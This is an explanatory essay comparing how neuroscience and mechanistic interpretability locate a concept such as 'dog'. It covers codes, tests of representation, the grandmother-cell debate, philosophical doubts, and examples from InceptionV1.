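# Can a concept such as "dog" be located in a brain as it can in an artificial neural network?

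## What it means to find a concept in a brain or a network

The concept "dog" is whatever lets a person or a machine treat different dogs, pictures of dogs and the word "dog" as the same kind of thing. Philosophers and psychologists have narrower definitions, but this one suits a search because it defines the concept by what it does. People have this concept. Many artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, appear to have it too, based on their performance.

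A researcher can stop an artificial neural network's training, record every part of it while it processes a picture of a dog, alter any part and run the same picture again. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability do this and report finding concepts inside networks. Neuroscientists have looked for concepts in brains for much longer, with far poorer access. Whether they could find a brain's concept of a dog in the same way depends on facts about brains and on what "find" and "where" mean, and much of the disagreement is about those words.

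### How units and neurons compute

An artificial neural network consists of units, each holding one number, called its activation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. If two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5. A negative weight means that activity in the sending unit lowers the sum. A simple function, such as one that returns zero below a threshold, usually then converts the sum into the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer might hold the brightness of each pixel in a photograph and the output layer a score for "dog", with hidden layers in between.

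Language models are more elaborate, but they still run on multiplication and addition. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how such a model cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, which successive layers adjust based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, and later layers may remove the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

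A network's weights start out random. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. Whatever the network has learned about dogs entered the weights this way, and no line of code is labeled "dog", so researchers have to search for the concept.

A neuron is a living cell that receives inputs from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each input briefly raises or lowers the cell's voltage. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre to the synapses on the next cells. A cell's spikes are all about the same size, so a recording is essentially a list of spike times, and experimenters often just count the spikes in the second after a dog or a car appears. The firing rate is the usual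 counterpart of an activation in an artificial network, and the strength of a synapse is the counterpart of a weight.

Artificial units only loosely resemble real neurons. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) stresses that real neurons exchange a rich mix of chemicals and have distinct working parts within the cell, while an artificial unit only sums its inputs and applies a function to the result. A neuron's spikes can also differ between two identical runs of an experiment, whereas an artificial network has that kind of randomness only if someone adds it.

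### Frozen weights and stopped activity

Researchers call a trained network frozen when its weights no longer change, but its activations still vary with the input. A photograph of a dog produces one set of activations and a photograph of a car produces another. In a simple network whose signals run only forwards, the same dog photograph produces the same activations every time. By contrast, even the simplest animals come to ignore a repeated stimulus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

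"Frozen" can also suggest activity stopped at one instant, which is much less useful for finding a concept. If a device captured the firing of every neuron in a woman's brain at noon, while she was filling in a tax form, the snapshot might contain no activity related to dogs. Yet she knew at noon what a dog was. Her knowledge must lie in whatever would have made her neurons respond suitably if a dog had walked in, which is largely the strengths of her synapses. Similarly, a network's weights hold its capacity to recognise dogs, and its activations show that capacity in use.

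To search for a concept by recording activity, a researcher presents many dogs and many other things and compares the responses. This requires connections that stay fixed during the recording. A network with frozen weights meets this condition exactly, while a living brain meets it to a degree that has to be measured.

### A cell, a region or a pattern

Someone who asks where the concept "dog" is located may be imagining a single cell that stands for it. The textbook caricature of this idea is the grandmother neuron, which fires only when a person thinks of their grandmother. A scheme in which each cell or unit stands for only one concept is called a dedicated code or, in older terminology, a localist code.

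Others mean a region that is more active for dogs than for other things, either a patch of the cortex (the brain's outer sheet) or a group of units in a network. Finding such a region does not show what each cell or unit in it contributes.

A concept may also be represented by a pattern of activity over many cells. In this kind of code, called a population or distributed code, each cell takes part in several concepts, and the combination of active cells identifies "dog". No single cell is the dog cell, but researchers can still locate the concept by specifying how active each cell is relative to the others. In a network, where each unit's activation can serve as a coordinate, researchers call such a set of proportions a direction. A population code is sparse if only a small share of cells responds to any one concept, and a very sparse code can look much like a dedicated one to an outside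 observer. Much of the debate about concept cells, human neurons that respond to one person or thing across pictures and names, is about whether they belong to a sparse code or a dedicated one.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to treat their choice of level of analysis as a hypothesis. They worry that when a method built to examine single units finds interesting ones, people tend to conclude that the network is organised by single units.

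### A network of four units

How to find a concept in a network depends on the code the network uses. Suppose a network has four units, each either on (1) or off (0). In a dedicated code, dog could be (1,0,0,0), wolf (0,1,0,0) and car (0,0,1,0). Checking unit 1 is then enough to tell whether the network has detected a dog.

The same four units could instead use a population code in which dog is (1,1,0,0), wolf is (1,0,1,0) and car is (0,0,1,1). Unit 1 alone no longer identifies a dog, because it is also on for wolves. A read-out, which is a further unit that computes a weighted sum of the four, can still pick out the dog. With weights (1,1,−1,0), the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for dog, 1 − 1 = 0 for wolf and −1 for car, so the read-out can count any sum above 0.5 as "dog".

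If we then remove unit 1, so that its activation is always 0, the dedicated code loses dog, which becomes (0,0,0,0), but wolf and car don't change. In the population code, every concept that used unit 1 changes a little.

| Concept | Pattern | Read-out | Pattern without unit 1 | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | (0,1,0,0) | 1 |
| Wolf | (1,0,1,0) | 0 | (0,0,1,0) | −1 |
| Car | (0,0,1,1) | −1 | (0,0,1,1) | −1 |

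Dog still scores above 0.5, and the other two still score below it. This is a small example of what connectionists call graceful degradation, in which damage makes a network somewhat worse at many things but doesn't make it fail completely at any of them. Graceful degradation isn't guaranteed, because removing unit 3 changes the scores to 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for car, so the network now classifies the wolf as a dog.

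Population codes can also represent more concepts with the same number of units. Four units can represent only four concepts in a dedicated code, but six if each concept switches on two units. However, a population code can be ambiguous when two things appear together. If activations add, a dog beside a car gives (1,1,1,1), and so does a wolf beside anything coded (0,1,0,1). In the dedicated code, a dog beside a car gives (1,0,1,0), which identifies both.

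### Four tests of a claimed location

If the concept of a dog is located at a particular place in a brain or network, activity there should accompany the concept and be specific to it. The activity should also be necessary for using the concept and sufficient to evoke it. These tests draw on *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the evidence neuroscientists offer for representations into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

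Sensitivity is the fraction of an observer's uncertainty about a feature that goes away once the observer knows the activity at the place. It equals I(s;r)/H(s), where s is the feature, here whether the thing shown is a dog, and r is the activity. The entropy H(s) measures the observer's uncertainty about s beforehand, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces it. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1. If dog, wolf and car turn up equally often, H(s) is 0.92 bits. Knowing the activity of unit 1 in the dedicated code removes all 0.92 bits, so its sensitivity is 1. In the population code, knowing unit 1's activity removes 0.25 bits, so its sensitivity is 0.27.

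High sensitivity to a feature is weak evidence of where it is located. A theorem shows that information about a feature can be lost along a causal chain but never gained, so all the information about dogs that the brain gets from a photograph is already present at the eye, yet nobody would say that the concept is there. Pohl and colleagues observe that the later stages of perception tend to stand out instead by responding to complex features, such as an object's category, and ignoring the rest.

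Finding a concept requires specificity, I(s;r)/H(r), which is the share of the variation in activity r that the feature s accounts for. A place that responds to dogs but also to fur, loud noises and the time of day has low specificity for dogs. Finding a concept also requires invariance, which means that the response to a dog stays the same whatever else varies, including the breed, the angle, the light and whether the dog is presented as a picture or a word. Pohl and colleagues count finding invariance across the senses as strong evidence. Its absence is harder to interpret, since a brain might represent the same thing separately for vision and hearing.

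All of these measures depend on what the experimenter thought to include. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, apples are red when ripe and green when unripe, so a cell that responds to colour will look like a cell for ripeness. Similarly, the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that a unit that responds to dog heads might be responding to an ear, an eye, the way fur parts, or something that tends to accompany dogs. The same problem arises in the four-unit network's population code, where unit 2 is on for dog and off for wolf and car. A researcher who tested only those three would call it a perfect dog unit, with sensitivity and specificity of 1. If a fox coded (0,1,1,0) is added and shown as often as the others, the unit's sensitivity to dogs drops to 0.38.

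A unit can be perfectly selective without being necessary. With unit 2 removed, the read-out gives 1 for dog, 0 for wolf and −1 for car, and dogs still pass. When the only inputs are dog, wolf and car, unit 1 is on exactly when unit 4 is off, so the two carry the same information, and recording their activity gives no basis for ranking one above the other. Yet removing unit 1 halves the dog's score, while removing unit 4 changes nothing, because the read-out gives it a weight of zero. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer can extract from a system and information that the system uses, and only an intervention shows whether the system uses the information in a given unit.

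A part of the brain can be necessary for recognising dogs without containing the concept of a dog. Cutting the optic nerves would stop a person recognising dogs by sight, but the concept is not in the optic nerves. He and colleagues therefore put more trust in a double dissociation, in which damage in one place harms one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. If damage to a part has no effect, that part may still normally be involved, because an undamaged part may have taken over its work.

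The remaining test is whether activity at the place is enough to produce the behaviour. When the four-unit network is shown a car, (0,0,1,1), artificially switching on unit 2, the most selective unit in the dog pattern, raises the read-out from −1 to 0, which is too low for the network to treat the car as a dog. Switching on units 1 and 2 together raises it to 1, so the full pattern is sufficient. He and colleagues note that sufficiency does not imply necessity, because the same behaviour might also arise in another way.

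Results are seldom a clear yes or no. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) treats such criteria as matters of degree, and a location in a brain or network can meet one criterion well and another poorly.

### The methods in pairs

The two sciences test claims like these with methods that match fairly closely.

| In a brain | In an artificial network | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
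| Recording the spikes of single cells | Logging the activations of units | Whether activity goes with the concept and is specific to it |
| Pattern analysis of brain scans | Trained probes | Whether a pattern over many cells or units goes with the concept |
| Lesion, or temporary silencing | Ablation | Whether the place is necessary |
| Stimulation | Steering | Whether activity there is enough |
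| Wiring map | Weights | None of the four directly: it gives the routes by which activity could arise |

Recording from a brain differs from recording from a network mostly in scale. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells for a limited time. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes recording every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and returning later to the same unchanged units.

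Pattern analysis and probing are forms of decoding, which means predicting from recorded activity what the person or network was shown. Keller and Eisenmann call them essentially equivalent. In both, the researcher takes recordings labelled "dog" or "not dog", fits a set of weights that tells them apart, and tests the weights on recordings not used in the fitting. Keller and Eisenmann put the typical volume element of a brain scan at 27 cubic millimetres, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a probe gets the exact activation of each unit. Researchers often restrict the decoder to a weighted sum because a single downstream neuron could compute one. Accuracy above chance shows that the recordings contain some information about the concept, but failure shows little, since a more flexible decoder might have succeeded. A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label,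 which is one reason for the interest in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to find candidate patterns without labels.

Lesions in people come from strokes and injuries, so they do not follow the boundaries an experimenter would choose. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb a region, and in animals researchers can use light to silence or activate individual neurons. Ablating a unit in a network takes one line of code, but researchers must choose what "off" means. The options He and colleagues list are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on a very different input. Steering adds to or subtracts from a network's activations along a direction, as switching on units 1 and 2 did above. Electrical stimulation of a brain is less precise because the current reaches whatever cells are nearby.

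Of these pairs, a brain's wiring map and a network's weights are the least equal. A complete wiring map would show which neurons connect to which but, according to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. A network's weights include both the sign and the strength of each connection, and together with an input they determine every activation that follows.

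## Four answers to the question

Researchers disagree about where a brain stores a concept such as "dog", and whether it stores it in one place. Some think each familiar concept has its own cells. Others think a concept is a pattern across cells that also serve other concepts. Many people who study artificial networks think finding a concept is the same problem in both cases, except that researchers have much worse access to the brain. A fourth group thinks the question rests on a mistake about what concepts are. Some of these positions are compatible. For example, someone who thinks concepts are patterns can also think neuroscientists can't find them only because they have poor access to the brain.

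### Cells of their own

The idea of a cell for each concept is best known from a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students about a fictional surgeon who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or in a caricature. The surgeon destroys all of these cells in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed character from a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy afterwards remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but has lost the concept of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story.

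Later retellings often describe one cell instead of 18,000, as Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) does. The one-cell version is easy to dismiss because the death of that cell would erase the concept of a grandmother. Gross points out that many cells could respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two might make no difference. Each cell would still be dedicated to her.

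Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already proposed such cells in earnest in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more specific shapes over a wider part of the visual field. Konorski reasoned that this progression continues until single cells respond to the things people notice, such as a face or an animal. He called these cells gnostic units and expected them to lie together in fields, each for one kind of thing. As further evidence, he cited patients who lose the ability to recognise faces in particular after brain damage, as they would if the damage had destroyed a face field. His map of the human cortex also has a field for animate objects, where a dog would presumably belong. A few years later Gross and his colleagues found cells in monkeys that fired selectively to faces and hands, and Konorski took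 them as confirmation.

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Perception then corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which represents a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. A high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. The concept "dog" has about the right complexity for such a neuron, but Barlow did not think that one cell could capture everything in a percept. According to Gross, he expected a small group of cells to do so and called them cardinal cells, in answer to William James, who had written in 1890 of a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. A brown dog running across a park might activate one cardinal cell for dogs, one for the colour and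 one for the running.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has since become the most persistent defender of dedicated cells. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that models with one unit per word, object or simple concept fit recordings from single neurons better than models with distributed patterns do. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* describes a cell that responds most strongly to one category and more weakly to similar ones, with recognition occurring once the cell's firing passes a threshold. A dog cell that also fires weakly at wolves would therefore be consistent with his view. Because his claim covers only familiar categories, the absence of cells for strangers' faces would be consistent with it too. Bowers complains that Chang and Tsao claimed in 2017 to have refuted grandmother cells after showing monkeys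 unfamiliar human faces. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* makes the same complaint about most of the evidence against the hypothesis. Bowers also notes that artificial networks sometimes develop highly selective units in training, which suggests that such units have some computational use.

Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that representing a concept with a single cell could be efficient because other parts of the brain can use that cell's output directly. Without such a cell, each of them would repeatedly have to interpret a pattern that might cover hundreds of thousands of cells. Roy counts cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells. Other researchers reserve the term for cells that respond to one individual, so they would include a cell for a particular pet but not one for dogs in general.

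Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the work that made concept cells famous, told Quanta Magazine that he is "very against" calling them grandmother cells, although they seem to support this view. His team estimated that millions of cells respond to each concept and that each cell responds to dozens of concepts, many of them related. A dedicated code could have millions of copies of each cell, but its cells would not respond to dozens of concepts unless one treats a group of related people or things as a single broader concept. Christof Koch, another member of the team, expects people to have neurons for things they meet all the time, including dogs, and says that he must have many for his own dog, Mr. Felix, but he was not describing a recording.

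David Plaut and James McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), attack the notion that a cell could stand for "one thing". They grant that a grandmother is a clear case. However, people see most of the dogs they pass in a park only once, so they must recognise these dogs from experience with others. A dedicated code therefore needs cells for classes, and it is unclear which classes should get them. If there is a cell for dogs, there might be one for greyhounds and another for greyhound puppies. Wherever the list stops, some situation will require a finer distinction than the code can make. A defender could give every dog a person has met its own cell and let all these cells help recognise the next dog. The knowledge used to recognise a dog would then be spread over many cells, as the rival theory claims.

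Plaut and McClelland gave the example of a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replied that a person needs a cell for that tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips. For everyone else a general tulip cell is enough, and the vividness of the particular flower could come from the cells active throughout the lower levels of the visual system. This answers the worry that a brain would run out of cells, but it is a large concession, because seeing a particular dog, as opposed to recognising it as a dog, would then involve a pattern over many cells.

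It is also hard in practice to test whether a cell is dedicated. Plaut and McClelland discuss a neuron, one of 850 that researchers recorded, that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. Like the fox in the four-unit example, a face outside the set might have activated it too, so recordings can show that a cell is highly selective but cannot prove that it is dedicated. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object after brain damage. How much this counts against dedicated cells depends on how the cells are arranged. A stroke destroys a patch of tissue, so if thousands of dog cells were scattered among cells for other things, no stroke would destroy all of them and spare the other cells.

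### Patterns over many cells

In *Distributed Representations*, the classic case for population codes, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) stress that such codes are compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. One region might handle mental images and another the structure of sentences, but two mental images would be two patterns over the same cells in the same region. They call this scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". On this view, an anatomist could point to the region that represents kinds of animal but not to a smaller spot for dogs, because the concept corresponds to a direction in the activity of the whole region's cells.

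One argument for patterns is that they can represent more concepts than dedicated units can, an advantage that grows quickly with the number of units. If each concept activates k of n units, there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) possible patterns, or about 17 trillion for 100 units with 10 active at a time. A network could not use all of them, because many share nine of their ten active units and would be easy to confuse. But two patterns chosen at random share only one active unit on average, so a network can still represent, with little confusion, far more than the 100 concepts that one unit per concept allows.

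Capacity matters less for a brain than these figures suggest. Quanta Magazine cites an estimate by psychologists that people distinguish about 20,000 concepts, and puts the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion. That is more than four million per concept. Even if only a small fraction of neurons were available, a brain could have dedicated cells for everything familiar. Neurons would run short only if every possible scene or stranger needed its own cell, and Bowers denies that they do.

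The argument from generalisation is better. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network that represents concepts as distributed patterns makes this inference automatically. To store the new fact, training changes the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the change also affects what the network infers about gorillas.

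In the four-unit network, dog is (1,1,0,0), wolf is (1,0,1,0) and car is (0,0,1,1). Suppose another unit stands for "fetches sticks" and its weights from the four units start at zero. To teach the network that dogs fetch, a researcher raises the weights from units 1 and 2 by 0.5 each. The pattern for dog now gives the new unit a score of 1. Wolf gives it 0.5 without any training on wolves, because wolf shares unit 1 with dog, and car gives it 0.

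If wolves turn out not to fetch, the researcher can train the network in turn on the facts that dogs fetch and wolves don't, dividing each correction equally between the active units. The weights from units 1, 2 and 3 then settle at 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so a dog still scores 1 and a wolf now scores 0. Most of the positive weight has moved to unit 2, which is active for dogs and inactive for wolves. Hinton and colleagues describe the same shift in a network that learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. The fact about chimpanzees becomes attached to whatever distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

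In a dedicated code, learning that dogs fetch changes only the dog unit's connections, not the wolf unit's. Defenders of dedicated cells can add a process that spreads activity from each unit to the units for similar concepts, as several models do. This produces the same generalisation by a separate mechanism. Hinton and colleagues admit that such a model is hard to tell from a distributed one, because in both cases many units are active for each concept. The main difference they see is that something arbitrary, such as the concept's name, is easy to attach to a dedicated unit.

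Advocates of patterns also cite graceful degradation, the gradual loss of performance as damage increases. Distributed networks can complete a pattern from part of it. A dog's tail seen behind a fence activates some of the units in the dog pattern, and their connections activate the rest. This helps when some of the input or some of the units are missing. But damage tolerance does not favour patterns over a dedicated code in which thousands of cells stand for the same concept. Heavier damage to a pattern code should make concepts with similar patterns get worse together, whereas in a dedicated code it could remove one concept and spare similar ones, as in Lettvin's story.

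Plaut and McClelland insist on distinguishing a network's activity from the knowledge in its weights. According to Hinton and colleagues, each weight in a distributed network helps to store many patterns, so a particular item has no single location in the network. A well-known 1981 model of reading, by contrast, has one unit for each word, and without the unit for "time" it no longer recognizes "time" as a word. The same model has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position. That layer is a dedicated code for letters but a distributed code for words, so a code can be called dedicated or distributed only with respect to a particular set of things.

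This distinction limits what we can learn from recordings. Plaut and McClelland observe that distributed activity can arise from either kind of stored knowledge. A neuroscientist who finds a broad pattern of activity for dogs therefore has not ruled out that the connections of a small set of cells hold the essential knowledge.

Patterns also have a drawback. Representing a chimpanzee eating an onion takes two patterns, which are hard to keep apart if they use the same units. Hinton and colleagues propose separate groups of units for the one that acts and the thing acted on. The dog would then be a pattern in one group for "the dog chased the man" and a pattern in the other group for "the man chased the dog". Someone looking for the concept would find at least two patterns and would need to explain what makes them the same concept.

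Defenders of dedicated cells can make a good reply to the pattern view by pointing to the four-unit network's read-out, which accepts dogs and rejects wolves and cars. The read-out looks like a dog cell, and a brain that can say the word "dog" might need something similar. Defenders of the pattern view can answer that speech and movement are also patterns, so one pattern can drive another without a dog cell in between. Experiments would then have to determine whether brains contain such cells.

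The experiment is hard to interpret, however, because the pattern view is compatible with almost any degree of selectivity. Plaut and McClelland say that their approach does not specify how many units should be active for each thing, or how similar the things that a unit responds to should be. They expect a network to develop dense patterns when similar inputs require similar outputs, and sparse ones when the pairing is arbitrary, as it is between faces and identities. A very selective cell therefore does not refute their view, and recordings alone could hardly show it to be false.

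### The same search with worse access

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the insides of artificial networks, lists six advantages his work has over a neuroscientist's. The list is a good summary of what someone would need to study a brain as he studies a network. Olah says he knows little about neuroscience, and he does not argue that brains and networks are alike.

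Two advantages of studying an artificial network rather than a brain are that researchers can record all of its activity and that they know its weights. They also know how each unit computes its activation, so Olah thinks they have, in principle, everything they need to work out what the network does. He reports that, with patience, one can read small algorithms directly from the weights.

Another advantage is that many units are copies. An image network typically uses units with identical weights to detect the same feature at every position in a picture, so a researcher who understands one of them understands the rest. Olah estimates that this reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers of some networks by a factor of 10,000 or more. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain about 1,000 distinct units on a generous count, few enough for a team to study every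 one. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons.

Olah's fourth advantage helps researchers distinguish a unit that detects dog heads from one that detects only an ear. In feature visualisation, a researcher starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Features appear in the final image because they made the unit more active. If a whole dog's head appears, with eyes and ears in the right places, the unit detects whole heads, whereas if only an eye appears, it mainly detects eyes. A watermark that happened to accompany pictures of dogs would also appear if the unit responded to it. However, researchers usually add constraints to keep the image looking natural, and these also influence what appears.

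Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and then optimising an image for that network. Olah doubts that this shows equally well what causes the neuron to respond, because the image may contain something that excites the artificial network but makes no difference to the real neuron.

The fifth advantage is control, since researchers can change individual weights as well as whole units. Olah cites work in which removing units deleted trees or windows from generated images. In other work he cites, removing units stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact. In another case, researchers rewrote a large part of a network by hand and put it back.

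Finally, different teams can study exactly the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on thousands of such known units when they examine new ones. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because electrodes are removed, patients go home and neurons change. Colleagues elsewhere cannot examine that neuron. Olah adds that his experiments have the moral benefit of not hurting animals.

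Several of these advantages depend on equipment. Better electrodes would record more cells, and better stimulation methods would control them more precisely. But no instrument would reduce 150 million neurons to 1,000 distinct ones, make two people's brains the same, or stop a living brain from changing. The access view must therefore also assume that these differences make the search longer without changing what there is to find.

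This answer also has to explain why researchers who can read every weight in an artificial network still disagree about what it represents, including whether it must contain "dog" as a separate item. Neuroscientists with better access to brains might have the same disagreement.

### Doubts about the question

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist, rejects the idea that neurons encode things. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that a neuron's response depends on many details of an experiment besides the one under study. A cell might fire ten spikes for a dog in one setting and ten for a wolf in another. The experimenter knows which setting applies, but the spike count doesn't convey this to the rest of the brain. A code also needs someone who knows what the symbols stand for, and the brain has no dictionary that pairs spikes with dogs. It has to build its knowledge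 of the world from relations between what it senses and what it does.

Brette's deeper complaint is that talk of codes suggests a causal chain from stimulus to code to response. But an animal's spikes act on other neurons and on muscles, and its movements change what it senses next. Someone who accepts this may prefer to call the concept of a dog an ability, shown in telling dogs from wolves, calling dogs and keeping away from the ones that growl. On this view, the ability belongs to the whole animal, as running does, so we should not expect to find it in one part of the brain.

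But one can still ask which muscles running depends on. Similarly, if silencing a group of neurons left a monkey unable to tell dogs from cats but otherwise unimpaired, the ability would depend on those neurons, whether or not the brain uses codes. Brette's argument therefore weakens claims based on decoding more than claims based on intervention. It also gives a reason to distinguish brains from some artificial networks, because a simple image classifier is a one-way chain from picture to answer, a description that Brette considers false of brains.

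A different objection is that brain activity cannot determine what a concept is about. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have been in the same internal state, yet the word "water" would have referred to a different liquid for each of them. Similarly, suppose the other planet has animals that look and behave exactly like dogs but share no ancestry with them. A woman on Earth has a concept of dogs and her double has a concept of those other animals, even though their brains match cell for cell.

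Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a person's community matters too. His example is a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. If the same man, with the same body and history, had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, he would have had a different belief, and it could have been true. On both arguments, someone who examined a brain in complete detail but knew nothing of its surroundings could not tell which concept it had.

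The same branch of philosophy separates the content of a representation from its vehicle, a distinction made in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for researchers on artificial networks. The content is what the representation is about, such as dogs. The vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content, such as the firing of certain neurons or a direction in a network. Putnam and Burge argued about content, so a vehicle can still have a location. Similarly, a word printed on a page has a definite position even though its meaning depends on how people use it.

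The post observes that network researchers use "feature" both for something a network contains and for a property of an image that its units detect. This usage conflates the question of whether a network represents dogs or merely fluffy things with the question of which units or directions represent them. Finding a direction that becomes active for dogs answers the second question. Answering the first requires tests with many other inputs, including fluffy things that are not dogs.

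In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that psychologists use the word "concept" for several kinds of knowledge that have little in common. A person may have a prototype of dogs, which summarizes what dogs are typically like. They may also have memories of particular dogs, and something like a theory of dogs, from which they can infer that a dog's puppies will be dogs and that shaving a dog does not change its species. They may use different kinds of knowledge for different tasks. Machery concludes that psychologists should drop the term "concept".

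If he is right, researchers could still look for the prototype, the memories and the theory separately, and might find them in different places. Experiments that use only pictures would probably find the knowledge used for quick visual recognition and miss the rest.

Similar doubts have arisen about artificial networks, though they are easy to study. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent some or many things as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all or nearly all things this way. The post accepts the weak claim as well supported but rejects the picture of a network as a large collection of directions, each with one simple meaning, partly because nobody can say which concepts are simple. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of breeds, and it is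 unclear whether a network should have separate directions for "dog" and "greyhound". Plaut and McClelland raised nearly the same problem for dedicated cells.

Longer lists of candidate directions do not solve this problem. The post gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six items are enough to describe how it works, but a sparse autoencoder with room for more may list nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Likewise, an item that responds to greyhounds might show that the network treats greyhounds as a unit, or only that the list was long enough to include them.

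The post also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation to question whether a network needs a separate item for everything it can do. A chess program may move its knights correctly through many interacting processes, none of which contains the rule for knights. A network might similarly separate dogs from wolves through many small tendencies. Something in it must eventually correspond to the answer "dog", but the reasons for the answer might not correspond to any single item.

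These doubts matter most to people who want a complete inventory of a network, for example to prove that it contains nothing dangerous. Someone who wants to find one concept needs only the weak claim to be true. The post acknowledges that searching for directions may be useful for finding examples, and that networks represent many interesting things explicitly. "Dog" could be one of them even if much else is tacit.

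### Facts that would help to decide

No experiment will settle whether a cell for greyhounds counts as a cell for dogs, or whether Putnam was right about water. Other parts of the disagreement depend on facts that researchers can investigate in brains, networks or both.

| Question of fact | What the answer would favour |
|---|---|
| Do any cells or units respond to dogs, in pictures and in words, and stay silent for wolves, foxes and everything else tested? | Many such cells would favour dedicated codes. Cells that each respond to a mixture would favour patterns. |
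| Can damage or silencing remove one concept and leave similar ones intact? | A clean loss would favour dedicated cells. Related concepts that fail together would favour patterns. |
| Do the usual methods give the right answer about a system that people already understand? | Success would support the view that neuroscientists mainly lack access. Failure would mean that better access is not enough. |
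| Do the same cells respond to dogs weeks later? | Stable cells would make a brain more like a frozen network. Changing cells would count against any fixed list of dog cells. |
| Do different brains and networks arrange dogs, wolves and cars in similar ways? | Similar arrangements would give the concept a form that researchers can compare across systems. Different ones would mean searching each brain afresh. |

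## What has been located in artificial networks

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks usually assume that researchers can find a concept such as "dog" in the network. They have found a great deal, starting with single units in image classifiers. They have since shifted to looking for directions in the space of possible activations and, in some recent papers, for whole regions of that space.

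### Units for dogs, cars and spiders

InceptionV1, the classifier with the car unit mentioned earlier, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. About a hundred are kinds of dog, but none is simply "dog". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found a unit that responds to dogs' heads at any angle. An image optimised to activate the unit contained dog heads, and the photographs that activated it most also showed dogs.

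They then used the weights to work out how the network computes this response. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads that face left and a mirror-image set detects heads that face right. Each set suppresses the other through negative weights. Later units have positive weights from both sets, so they respond to a head facing either way.

A simplified version shows why the suppression matters. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one, each either 0 or 1. The left unit computes l − r and the right unit computes r − l, with negative results set to zero, and a final unit adds the two. The total is 1 for a head facing either way and 0 for a jumble of parts with equal evidence for both. A unit that only added l and r would give the jumble 2, more than the 1 it would give a real head. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced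 the arrangement with suppression.

The weights also specify how parts should be arranged. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the units it connects detect. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares an unexamined network to a computer program in which nobody knows what any variable stands for.

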